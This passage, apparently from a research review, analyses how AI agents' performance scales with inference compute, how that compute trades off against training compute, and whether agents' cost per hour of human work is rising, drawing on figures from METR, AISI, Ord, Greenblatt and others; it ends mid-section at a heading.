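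OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth more than $7,000. The organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Willison (2026) describes OpenAI's chart as showing a median of about $50 a day in April and $150 in June, and guesses that the jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

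In the MirrorCode tests, the 19-day run cost about $137 a day, and the gotree run would have cost about $430 if it had lasted 24 hours. The median researcher's $600 bill would therefore pay for between one and four such agents working around the clock. However, researchers at an AI company have unusually good access to compute, and the $600 price includes the company's margin.

The heaviest users outside the research teams run agents on a similar scale. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026, the top 1% of daily users at OpenAI regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day by using several agents at once. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) reports that the top user's consumption grew about a million-fold, from 100,000 tokens a month more than six years earlier. That implies about 100 billion tokens a month, enough for a hundred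 MirrorCode runs at the original limit.

### When does more compute help?

AISI concludes that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an attack, and least where feedback is weak or missing. The benchmark results mostly support this. Agents could run code on FrontierMath, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, but had no tools on HealthBench or Humanity's Last Exam.

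McFadyen and colleagues tested the idea more directly by giving feedback in half of the attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers raised the success rate by 25 points when the agent learned whether each one was right, and by 9 points when it didn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 points with feedback and 13 without. Feedback made no significant difference on TerminalBench and FrontierMath, perhaps because agents could already check much of their work there. An agent answering real exam questions isn't told when it has guessed right and can stop, so the 25-point gain overstates what extra compute would achieve in ordinary use.

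HealthBench fits the explanation less well, because seeing the score after each answer did little to make extra tokens useful. One or two revisions helped, but agents made 90% of their gain from revising within three submissions. The bottleneck may be medical knowledge, which a model can't gain by thinking longer, or the way the test grades answers.

Extra compute can also make an agent's answer worse. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the agent later replaced that answer. When they counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most of the tests. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where agents often found a good answer and then made it worse. Success rates didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro.

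Even when an agent can check its work, one long session may be a poor way to use a large amount of compute. Liu and colleagues ran four agents, including Claude Code and Codex, for 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, such as making a program faster or packing shapes into less space. They rated the best solution at each point with Elo, the rating system used in chess, and compared the agents' progress with that of starting afresh many times. If one side makes ten independent attempts and the other makes one, each of the 11 attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the side with ten has 10 to 1 odds of winning, which corresponds to a lead of 400 Elo points. Fresh attempts therefore gain exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in compute.

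Several agents gained faster than that at first, but by the largest budgets all four gained more slowly, though they were still improving. On one packing problem, the agent fell behind the 400-point rate after 38 million tokens. Liu and colleagues then split 100 million tokens among three separate sessions and kept the best result. This beat one long session by 264 points, equivalent to winning 82% of comparisons, and beat ten short sessions by 355. They suspect that an agent commits early to one approach, which then becomes harder and harder to abandon. People seem to do better, since the best human contestants in programming contests lasting 10 to 14 days improved faster the longer they worked.

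The best way to split a budget among attempts depends on the task. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the largest budget among ten attempts and counted a success if any of them worked, the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. On the three tests with tools, it rose by only 3 to 6 points, and only when the total budget was close to the limit, because a tenth of a smaller budget was too little to finish the work. Newer models gained less from splitting, and three of them did better on FrontierMath with a single long attempt.

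### Newer models and the cost of finding the ceiling

Newer models gain more from large token budgets on some kinds of task. In AISI's hacking tests, the length of task that the best models can complete has grown about 60% faster over the past year with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. McFadyen and colleagues found that the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens was larger for newer models on the capture-the-flag challenges, with a weaker trend on TerminalBench and FrontierMath. They found little or no trend on the other three benchmarks. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* also reports that the largest useful budget grows over time, but it finds no consistent trend in the gain per token.

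But newer models solve some tasks with fewer tokens. By McFadyen and colleagues' estimates, the newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens on a typical capture-the-flag challenge as a model released a year earlier. The ratio was about a half on HealthBench, two thirds on TerminalBench and four fifths on SWE-Bench Pro, with no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. These figures cover only tasks that a model solved in at least two attempts. The two findings are compatible because a newer model can finish an old task sooner and also keep making progress on a harder one where its predecessor got stuck. However, AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

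If a model's performance depends on its compute budget, a single score is a poor measure of what it can do. In his 2026 conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown argued that such scores hide trends that matter for both safety and capability. He proposed publishing curves of performance against compute. He also wanted companies' preparedness frameworks, their rules for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need extra safeguards, to account for realistic heavy use. METR (2026) makes a similar point about common practice in its own field. A score at one fixed budget is good enough if performance levels off early, but much less useful if performance keeps rising.

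Finding where performance stops rising may cost more than testers can afford. Running one model five times on AISI's 71 capture-the-flag challenges costs about $3,600 at the average price per run, and every model's performance was still rising at the end of its budget. Epoch AI's leaderboard needs 90 runs per model. If each cost as much as the $2,600 run, the total would be $234,000, and a budget ten times larger could push it above $2 million. AISI is trying to predict results at high budgets from cheaper runs, but lists this as an open problem.

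## Can thinking longer replace more training?

Agents can get better results from a larger token budget or a better-trained model. The exchange rate between the two is how many times more inference compute it takes to make up for a given cut in training compute. If a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs 20 times as much inference to match a stronger one, someone who has only the weaker model can still match the stronger one on a few important tasks. If it needs a million times as much, or can never match it, only more training will help.

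### Early estimates

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured the rate in Hex, a board game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns a game by playing against itself. Before each move, the program searches a tree of continuations and runs its network once for every position in the tree. Jones trained the networks with trees of 64 positions, then tested them on the 9×9 board with trees of 1 to 512 positions.

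Each tenfold increase in training compute cut the search needed for the same strength of play by a factor of about 15, until the search tree was down to a single position. Ten times more search could replace about seven times more training. Jones had thought that improving play through search took much less compute than improving it through training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. His explanation is that a search has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

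Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, looked for similar trade-offs elsewhere. They fitted curves to published results for four techniques: changing the mix of model size and training data, removing unimportant parameters, tree search, and sampling many answers. They found too little data to do the same for a fifth, chain of thought. The table gives the savings they expected relative to models like GPT-4. The last column converts each range into the amount of training that ten times more inference would replace.

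| Kind of task | Increase in inference compute | Cut in training compute | Training worth 10× inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100× | about 10× | 3 to 10× |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 100 to 1,000× | about 100× | 5 to 10× |
| Answers that are cheap to check | 100,000 to 1,000,000× | 1,000 to 10,000× | 3 to 6× |

Ord likewise summarises this work as showing that ten times more inference improves performance about as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training (the initial training on text), and that the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases. Villalobos and Atkinson excluded tasks that depend on specific facts, which a model can't recover by thinking longer.

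The gains level off mainly because the system has to pick the right answer from many attempts. AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, generated large numbers of programs. When it could submit only ten, about 28 times more inference replaced ten times more training. Beyond that, extra samples stopped helping because the filter missed the good ones. With unlimited submissions, the performance curve kept rising. But the millionfold range in the table comes from extending that curve over twice the range of the data, and Villalobos and Atkinson had little confidence in it. On easier mathematics problems, even unlimited attempts eventually stopped helping.

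The rate at which search can replace training also changes with the level of play. In a repeat of the Hex experiment, weak players needed 40 times more search to make up for 10 times less training. Near perfect play, 13 times more search made up for 40 times less training, because larger networks couldn't reach perfect play without search.

Even when inference is an inefficient substitute for training, using more of it saves compute overall if the model handles few tasks. Training the hypothetical model from earlier takes 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a short answer takes 3 × 10¹³. If a developer cut the training compute by a factor of ten and compensated with 30 times more inference per answer, the extra inference would cancel out the saving after 2.8 billion answers. A company that answers 300 million questions a day would reach that point in just over nine days, but a single user never would.

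### A small model against one 14 times larger

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, directly compared the two uses of compute on language models. They gave PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, 500 problems from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. One way to use extra compute was to have a version of the model trained for revision revise its own answers. The other was to search for better solutions, guided by a second model that scored each step. The team sorted the problems into five difficulty levels, based on how often the model solved each one in 2,048 tries, and chose the best method for each level. This needed as little as a quarter of the compute required to sample many answers and take the highest-scoring one.

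The opponent was a model with about 14 times as many parameters, which answered each problem once. For a fair comparison, both sides had to use the same total compute for training and inference combined. The larger model costs 14 times as much to train and 14 times as much per token, so the small model may spend the whole difference on thinking. If M is the ratio of the two sizes, and R is the number of tokens the larger model will write over its lifetime divided by the number of tokens in its training data, then:

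- increase in the small model's inference compute = M + 3 × (M − 1) ÷ R

The factor of 3 appears because training takes three times as much compute per token as inference. With M = 14, the three cases Snell and colleagues tested work out as follows.

| Lifetime use (R) | Inference compute allowed to the small model |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times as much |
| 0.79 | 63 times as much |
| 22 | 16 times as much |

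The small model generally did better on easy and medium problems when R was low. On hard problems, or when R was high, the larger model usually did better. No method made much progress on the hardest fifth. Snell and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of compute are not interchangeable one for one.

Parts of the design favoured the small model. The larger model got no extra thinking time, and the team didn't count the compute spent on sorting problems by difficulty. They also increased the larger model's size without giving it more training data, which is usually not the best use of training compute. But the small model used its extra thinking time poorly. With a naive approach, it turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones when it revised them, so the team needed a vote or a scoring model to recover the correct answers.

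The dependence on difficulty also follows from theory. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified mathematical model of sampling several answers and choosing among them with a scoring function. In this model, extra samples help more than extra training data when the scoring function is good and the task is easy enough, and the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

The equal-compute rule doesn't apply to anyone who already has a model's weights. They only need to know whether the model can reach the required level within their budget.

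### What reasoning models changed

Snell and colleagues had to train a special version of their model because ordinary models of the time were bad at correcting themselves. OpenAI's o1 and its successors learn to do this through reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-reward training. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compares two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and the reasoning model 3.7, which was probably trained from it. For the same number of tokens, 3.7 did only slightly better. Most of its gain came from chains of thought about 30 times longer, which the training had taught it to use well. The early studies treated training and inference as substitutes, but here a little extra training, perhaps 1% of the total, made much more inference worthwhile.

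Developers can also plan for heavy inference before they train a model. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) fixed separate budgets for training and inference compute, then searched for the best combination of model size, training data and number of attempts. An inference budget of 140 billion FLOP per token, for example, allows one attempt by a model with 70 billion parameters or ten by a model with 7 billion. They fitted their formulas to results from 106 models on eight simple tasks. The best choice was a much smaller model than usual, trained on far more than the customary 20 tokens per parameter and sampled many times. Models the team trained this way beat conventional ones at the same inference budget.

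The models were tiny, with at most 901 million parameters. Roberts and colleagues also counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, which assumes a perfect checker is available. Their results therefore show how to divide compute well when checking takes no compute, and their numbers may not carry over to large agents.

The old finding that gains fade after a few tenfold increases in inference compute looks less secure in 2026. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, distinguishes models that improve only up to the largest amount of compute they used per task in training from models that keep improving well past it, an ability he calls compute extrapolation. He thinks this ability is recent and that AI companies are still learning to produce it, and he expects it to improve as models manage their context better and work in larger teams. Every model in AISI's hacking tests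 was still improving at 50 million tokens, which at least shows that the ceiling can be very high.

Most published curves for a single chain of thought end before the chain fills a modern context window of about a million tokens. In a 2026 forum comment, Ord guesses that the curves flatten somewhat beyond that point because the model must work from summaries of its earlier thoughts. Several agents working in parallel might then use the compute better than one long chain, though they would also have to read summaries of each other's work.

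### How much reinforcement learning is a longer think worth?

OpenAI's announcement of o1 included separate charts of how its score on AIME, an American mathematics exam, rose with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the compute used for inference. As Ord reads them, 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

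Both charts show compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, so equal distances represent equal multiples of compute. The training line is about half as steep as the inference line, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases. A rise from 20% to 80% would then take 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning, compared with 100 times more for inference.

Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* explains that a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic compute axis still means that compute rises steeply with score. On the inference chart, every ten-point gain multiplies the compute by about 2.2. Raising the score from 70% to 80% adds about 54 times as much compute as the model needed to reach 20%.

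Ord checked his estimate against later models. A chart from the launch of o3, o1's successor, shows the score rising from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold. o3 had roughly ten times more reinforcement learning than o1 and needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score. On two other benchmarks, GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3. This last comparison is weak support because Ord only assumes that GPT-5 had another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning.

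Ord then extends the estimate to pre-training. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pre-training compute than the one before. Citing Jones, as well as Villalobos and Atkinson, Ord equates that with 1,000 times more inference, and so with a million times more reinforcement learning. The 1,000-fold figure is at the high end of the early results. By Jones's own rate, 100 times more training is worth 225 times more inference (15 × 15), which would equal about 50,000 times more reinforcement learning.

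Reinforcement learning was still worthwhile while it made up a tiny part of training compute. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase from 1% to 10% of pre-training compute raises the total by about 9%. But a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Another tenfold increase from there would multiply total training compute by 5.5. Ord concluded in November 2025 that after perhaps one or two more jumps, most further gains from this kind of scaling would have to come from longer thinking, which requires extra compute every time the model is used.

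In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain objects that OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes and that Ord's slopes are based on a small number of points. Ord partly answers this with a version of the charts that marks relative compute on the axes, which confirms the hundredfold range, though the absolute amounts remain secret.

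The small number of data points is a more serious problem, because a small error in the slope causes a large error in the result. Without rounding, a rise from 33% to 66% for a hundredfold increase in training implies that a gain of 60 percentage points needs about 4,300 times more training. Ord gets 10,000 times by rounding the slope down to half that of the inference chart.

Denain's strongest objection is that training methods improve. In one study of reinforcement learning for language models, a newer method gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as an older one, although at a far smaller scale than o1. Doubling the gain would halve the number of tenfold increases needed from four to two, so the 10,000-fold figure would fall to 100-fold, the same as for inference. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning when it cost so little. The 10,000-fold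 figure is best read as a rough description of OpenAI's training methods in 2024 and early 2025.

Despite their dispute, Denain agrees with Ord that when a model can solve a task at all, adding inference often seems more efficient than adding reinforcement learning. He thinks inference may do even better than Ord estimates, because Ord looks mainly at longer reasoning and leaves out methods such as choosing the best of many attempts.

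### Tasks that no budget could reach

Denain also points out that reinforcement learning has let models do tasks they previously couldn't do with any amount of inference, including many of the tasks METR uses. These tasks have no exchange rate between training and inference compute, because the weaker model never reaches the stronger one's level.

If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With 100 attempts, that chance is 63% if p is 1%, but only about one in ten million if p is one in a billion.

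Long tasks can push p that low. Suppose a job has 100 steps and a single uncorrected error ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about one attempt in 38,000. If better training raises that rate to 99%, it finishes more than one in three. Without that training, the model would need about 14,000 times as many attempts per success, and a way to recognise the one success among tens of thousands of failures.

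Real agents can notice and fix errors, so they often do much better than this. But Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, found a similar pattern in DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models, which are smaller models trained on a stronger model's outputs. On four kinds of arithmetic and algorithmic problem, the chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially as the problem grew. It fell more slowly for larger models, though each increase in size helped less than the one before. Among these models, larger ones could solve larger problems, but they did not use fewer tokens, so they saved no compute on problems a smaller model could already solve.

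Training and inference are also hard to separate on the newest tasks. Denain accepts Ord's point that reinforcement learning enables models to do hard tasks largely by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs. Many of these tasks take more steps, and more reinforcement learning doesn't seem to fit additional steps into the computation of a single token. A model newly able to do a week-long project still has to read the files, write the code and run the tests.

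### When does a better model remove the need?

The best available model needs a large token budget for tasks at the edge of its ability, especially long ones, because no stronger model exists to do them in fewer tokens and the developer can't quickly replace the extra thinking with more training. The extra tokens also have to go to tasks where they help. These include tasks with answers that an agent can check and, according to Ord, methodical reasoning and work that takes people a long time. A user can spend 1,000 times more on one hard mathematics problem and nothing extra on the rest, whereas a larger model costs more to run on every task.

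Later training often removes much of the need for longer thinking. By Denain's figures, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used 5 million to reach about the same score that December. Some of o4-mini's tokens were evidently making up for the model's weaknesses and were not needed for the problems themselves.

A weaker model can match a stronger one by using more inference if it already succeeds occasionally, something can check its work, and its owner has few tasks or plenty of time. Early estimates suggest that a model with 100 times less training would need roughly 200 to 1,000 times more inference to compensate. If the models are the same size, a task that takes a person an hour and a strong agent 2 million tokens would take the weaker model 400 million to 2 billion tokens. These figures are rough because the estimates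 come from board games and from language models that didn't yet reason at length. At 35 tokens per second, a single copy would need more than four months to write 400 million tokens, though it could finish far sooner if most of them were cached input.

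## Are agents using more compute for the same work, or doing more work?

If a company's agent used $10 of compute per task last year and $40 this year, its tasks may have become four times as long, or the company may be paying four times as much for the same work. Compute per task is the product of two numbers:

- compute per task = human hours × compute per human hour

Compute per human hour is the compute an agent uses on a task divided by the hours a skilled person would need to do it. On a fixed amount of hardware, longer tasks don't reduce the amount of human work an agent can do per day unless they also raise this ratio. If an eight-hour job takes eight times the compute of a one-hour job, the machine needs eight times as long to finish it but still does the same amount of human work per day. It would do only an eighth as much if compute per human hour rose eightfold.

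The table compares three invented models, each replacing an engineer who costs $120 an hour.

| | Longest task it can do | Cost of that task | Cost per human hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 hour | $12 | $12 |
| New model A | 4 hours | $48 | $12 |
| New model B | 4 hours | $384 | $96 |

Both new models cost more per task than the old one. Model A's successors could handle longer and longer tasks at a tenth of the engineer's cost. Model B already costs 80% as much as the engineer, so its successors can't make the same kind of gain again and stay cheaper than a person.

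### Ord's case for rising hourly costs

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) argues that recent progress looks partly like model B. It starts from METR's time horizons. METR runs each model on more than a hundred software tasks, fits a curve to its success rate against task length, and reports the length at which the curve crosses 50% (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). That length has grown from a few seconds for GPT-2 to a few hours for the models Ord discusses.

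Ord notes that over the same seven years, models grew about 4,000-fold in parameters and the number of tokens they generate per task grew about 100,000-fold. Together, those figures imply that compute per task grew 400-million-fold, while tasks became only about 3,600 times as long. Compute per human hour would then have risen about 110,000-fold, or a few thousandfold if the newest models use only a thirtieth of their parameters for each token. But this comparison starts from a model far too weak to work as an agent, so it can't show whether compute per human hour is still rising.

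For the recent trend, Ord looked at costs in dollars. METR's total spending wasn't useful for this, because METR keeps running a model until its performance stops improving, and sometimes long after that. He instead used a chart that METR had published with its GPT-5 results, which plots the time horizon a model reaches against the cost per task, on logarithmic axes.

Ord divided cost by time horizon to get an hourly cost. On this chart, points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1, and lower hourly costs are further left. Human engineers roughly follow one of these lines, at $120 an hour at best, because their eight-hour tasks cost about eight times as much as their one-hour tasks. The models' curves rise at first and then flatten.

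For each model, Ord drew the line of constant hourly cost that just touches its curve. The model's hourly cost is lowest at the point where they touch, which he calls the sweet spot. Before that point, 10% more spending lengthens the time horizon by more than 10%, and after it by less. He also marked a saturation point, where 10% more spending adds only 1%. He admits that the 1% is arbitrary, but he needed a cutoff because METR had run some models much further into the flat part of their curves than others.

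The cheapest rates ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3. Costs rose steeply beyond those points. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour where its curve flattened. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, or about $10 and $240 per task. Tasks 2.7 times as long therefore cost about 25 times as much. At its full time horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, almost three times the engineer's rate.

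An agent working at its time horizon also fails half the time. Retrying only partly solves this. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Across the chart, longer time horizons went with higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spots and the saturation points. Ord considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that unsustainable spending explains part of METR's trend. If so, agents would first reach each new task length at an impractical price, and everyday use would fall further and further behind METR's trend.

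### How far the chart supports this

Ord acknowledges that his chart covers few models and that some curves jump at the end because a model didn't give its answer until the last moment. He also didn't plot hourly cost against release date or calculate a trend line, which matters because his question is about change over time. The two cheapest models, Sonnet 3.5 from 2024 and Grok 4 from July 2025, had the same best hourly rate.

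The highest costs are for OpenAI's models, but METR only estimated those prices from the cost of the older o1, and Ord suspected that the true costs could be several times lower. A later METR chart, which uses tokens instead of dollars and includes more models, also shows longer time horizons with higher token use, but a smaller gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others.

Ord's division can also overstate the hourly cost, even with better prices. The cost on the chart is a spending limit for each task, and any run that hasn't finished by that limit counts as a failure. The time horizon comes from a curve fitted to all the tasks, so successes on four-hour tasks raise it even if it ends up well below four hours. Those successes count only if the limit is high enough to pay for them. Suppose a model spends $5 for every hour a task would take a human, so a four-hour task costs $20.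 If its time horizon is 1.6 hours, dividing the $20 limit by 1.6 gives $12.50 an hour, two and a half times the true rate.

### Greenblatt's distinction

In February 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied to Ord in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. The post also plots task length against spending, but it tracks the best result that any available model can achieve at each budget, which Greenblatt calls the frontier.

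Greenblatt expects AI costs to grow roughly in line with task length at first, as human costs do. Beyond some length, each further gain takes disproportionately more compute. A better model can improve on this in two ways. It can extend the range in which costs stay proportional, so that agents do longer tasks at the same fraction of the human cost. Or it can make better use of very large budgets, so that agents do longer tasks but at a higher fraction of the human cost. Greenblatt would call only the second kind of progress inference scaling, because it runs out once agents cost as much as people.

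He suspects that the frontier mostly moved in the first way during 2025. The AI systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad are a likely exception, because some of the key advances probably came from using much more compute relative to human cost. But his curves use what he labels as fake data, so they illustrate the distinction and aren't evidence of which way the frontier moved.

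Greenblatt and Ord largely agree about what happens when someone pushes a single model to its limit. Greenblatt gives an example of poor but still useful returns, in which eight times more compute doubles the length of task a model can do, so compute per human hour quadruples with each doubling. At that rate, tasks 2.7 times as long would take about 19 times more compute, not far from the 25-fold increase in cost that Ord found for GPT-5. Ord's figures for GPT-5 may therefore show one model working beyond its efficient range, which leaves open whether each new generation has to work further beyond its own.

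### Tokens per human hour

AISI's finding that tokens grow roughly in proportion to human time supports Greenblatt's point that longer tasks simply take more work.

The relation between token use and task length doesn't establish how token use changes across model generations, however. If every new model used three times as many tokens as its predecessor on every task, tokens per human hour would triple with each release, even though an eight-hour task could still need exactly eight times the tokens of a one-hour task within each generation. AISI also kept only the most token-efficient run on each task, so its data wouldn't show whether newer models use more tokens on a short task that an old model solved with few.

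Usually only newer models solve the longer tasks. If those models needed far more tokens per human hour, the minimum number of tokens needed to solve a task should grow faster than task length, with an exponent above 1. AISI didn't find this, but the evidence is weak because long tasks may need fewer tokens per human hour for other reasons.

AISI's results for hacking tasks at fixed token budgets are more useful here. Dividing the budget by the length, in human hours, of the tasks a model completes 80% of the time gives the number of tokens the agent is allowed to use per hour of human work.

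| | Task length with 2.5 million tokens | Tokens per human hour | Task length with 50 million tokens | Tokens per human hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A recent model | 40 minutes | 3.8 million | 4 hours | 12.5 million |
| The best models in July 2026 | 2 hours | 1.3 million | 14 hours | 3.6 million |

Giving the same model a larger budget roughly triples its tokens per human hour, which is the effect Ord describes. At the same budget, the better models need about a third as many tokens per human hour as the weaker one. With 50 million tokens, the better models handle tasks 21 times as long as the weaker model does with 2.5 million, at about the same number of tokens per human hour, which is the kind of progress Greenblatt has in mind.

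The number of tokens needed for the same work has also fallen over time. AISI had previously estimated that the length of hacking task the best models can complete with 2.5 million tokens had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The token budget per hour of human work therefore halved every 4.7 months, a nearly sixfold fall per year. Compute per token may have risen because newer models can be larger, but active parameters would have to grow almost sixfold a year to cancel out the fall. The 4,000-fold growth in total parameters over seven years that Ord reports averages only about 3.3-fold a year.

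Budgets are only upper limits, though. If older models stopped improving long before 2.5 million tokens, they needed fewer tokens per human hour than this calculation assumes, and the true fall was smaller.

McFadyen and colleagues compared model generations on the same tasks and found that newer models used fewer output tokens on four of six benchmarks. The savings were similar when the team kept only tasks that every model had solved, so the mix of tasks doesn't explain them. The larger gains came from solving more tasks, on all six benchmarks, and solving them more reliably, on five. There is therefore no sign that newer models use more tokens for the same work on old tasks, but this doesn't show how much compute they use per human hour on tasks that only they can do.

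### Cost data from 2026

Dollar figures from 2026 mostly suggest that agents are still much cheaper than people. In the January 2026 AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, METR's David Rein says METR had been using a limit of about 8 million tokens per task. Even on METR's longer tasks, he says, this was at least ten times cheaper than paying a person with the right expertise. Rein expects very long tasks to become expensive as models get better at using extra compute.

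Readers of Greenblatt's post proposed testing directly whether inference costs on METR's tasks double faster than the time horizon does. A comment on the Redwood Research post links to an analysis of METR's public data that addresses this question. For each model, it divides the cost of successful runs on tasks near the model's time horizon by the human cost of the same tasks. The median ratio for the best models was about 3%, with no upward trend across generations. GPT-5 succeeded on tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, whereas under Ord's method, reaching a time horizon in that range would take a budget of over $10 per task.

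Successful runs are a biased sample because agents may succeed mainly on cheap tasks. Including failed runs raised the costs of o1-preview, o1 and o3, but costs still showed no upward trend. The costs are also estimates, because METR's data give only total tokens per run, without separating input from output.

The same analysis also set a maximum cost for each task, from 1/4 to 1/32 of the human price, and counted more expensive successes as failures. Under every limit, the time horizon still doubled about every three months. Progress under a fixed limit can't come from spending a growing share of the human price, so this is strong evidence against Ord's reading for METR's tasks.

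If agents cost 3% as much as people, users could spend about 33 times as much on them before reaching human cost. In Greenblatt's example of poor returns, doubling the task length takes eight times as much compute, so that extra spending would allow tasks about 3.2 times as long. Rein's best guess, with very low confidence, is that time horizons have doubled every four months since 2024. At that pace, better models would bring the same gain in about seven months.

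Gundlach and colleagues (2026), quoted in METR's (2026) review of ways to measure agents' ability, found that a fixed level of ability gets dramatically cheaper over time, while the best available performance keeps getting more expensive. The tasks in a fixed benchmark represent the same number of human hours each time it is run, so higher spending means more money per human hour attempted. But a newer model also solves more of the tasks, so the cost per human hour of successful work may have risen less, or even fallen.

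METR has also compared agents with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where both can keep improving their results. For this comparison, METR (2026) introduced the expenditure horizon in July 2026, defined as the budget at which an agent and a human make equal progress. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that each 1% gain in speed takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500.

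METR started its agents from a contest record set in March 2026. When it checked their final programs, it found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no real progress. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The highest expenditure horizon, the point beyond which a human would have been the better investment, was $3,300. METR attributes this to agents being able to find only certain kinds of improvement. They find those after spending little and then stall, so a second run doesn't double the gain.

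These figures are a poor measure of inference compute, because running experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. At METR's estimated rate of return, $3,300 would buy about 21 hours of human work. If 10% to 30% of the agent's $3,300 went on inference, the inference cost roughly $16 to $47 per human hour replaced. This is well above the $1.29 that GPT-5 cost for a whole task of one to two hours, but below the $150 an hour that METR assumes for a human. The problem is also unusually hard, because people had already spent about two years making the program faster.

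Newer models may cost less per human hour. Claude Opus 5 is newer than the models METR tested. According to Anthropic figures reported by The Decoder, it doubled Opus 4.8's performance on the Frontier-Bench test at a lower cost per task, and took 26% fewer steps on average for similar performance.

Some long tasks are cheap too. Claude Opus 4.7's gotree run in MirrorCode cost 37 cents to $3.14 per human hour, close to the best rates in Ord's chart, where the models could handle tasks of only a few hours at most. This single success, on a task with excellent automatic feedback, shows that weeks of work don't have to cost more per hour, but not that this is typical.

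All of this evidence measures dollars or tokens, not compute. If the price of computing halved over two years, the same cost per human hour would buy twice as much compute at the end. Companies can also change their prices without changing the models. The dollar data are therefore good evidence that agents aren't becoming less affordable, but weaker evidence that they aren't using more compute for the same work.

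### The measurement that would decide it

A direct test would run several generations of models on the same tasks, with known human times, at many different budgets. For each model and budget, it would calculate:

- compute per human hour = compute per attempt ÷ (success rate × human hours)

Dividing by the success rate accounts for the compute used on failed attempts. If the result at each model's own time horizon stays flat across generations, agents are doing more work; if it rises, they are using more compute for the same work. The calculation has to use FLOP, or at least the number of active parameters and separate counts of new input, cached input and output tokens. Experiments and other costs should be recorded separately, because they can be much larger than the cost of inference.

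METR describes a similar measure in its review, the ratio of human to agent spending at the same score. Unlike the expenditure horizon, this ratio still works when agents beat humans at every budget. But it can differ from one score to another, so a test would need to report it at several scores. METR also recommends telling agents their budget in advance, because someone with a week to work plans differently from someone with a day.

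Task lengths are also uncertain. METR's human times come mostly from contractors who didn't know the projects, so they probably overestimate how long an experienced employee would take. If the employee needed half the time, compute per human hour would double for every model, but the trend would stay the same. More seriously, METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Estimates for longer tests such as MirrorCode are uncertain too. The range for gotree, 2 to 17 weeks, is wide enough to hide an eightfold change in compute per human hour.

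Open-weight models would be the easiest place to start, because their active parameter counts are public and researchers can run them on their own hardware. Running successive versions of Kimi or DeepSeek on the same tasks would show the trend in actual FLOP, though only for models some months behind the best ones.

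## How quickly does the compute for a given ability fall?

Researchers mostly track the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score rather than the compute, because most companies keep the size of their best models secret. By most estimates, that price falls at least fivefold a year. The compute falls more slowly, probably about threefold a year, because part of the price drop comes from cheaper chips and competition between companies.

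### What the price estimates measure

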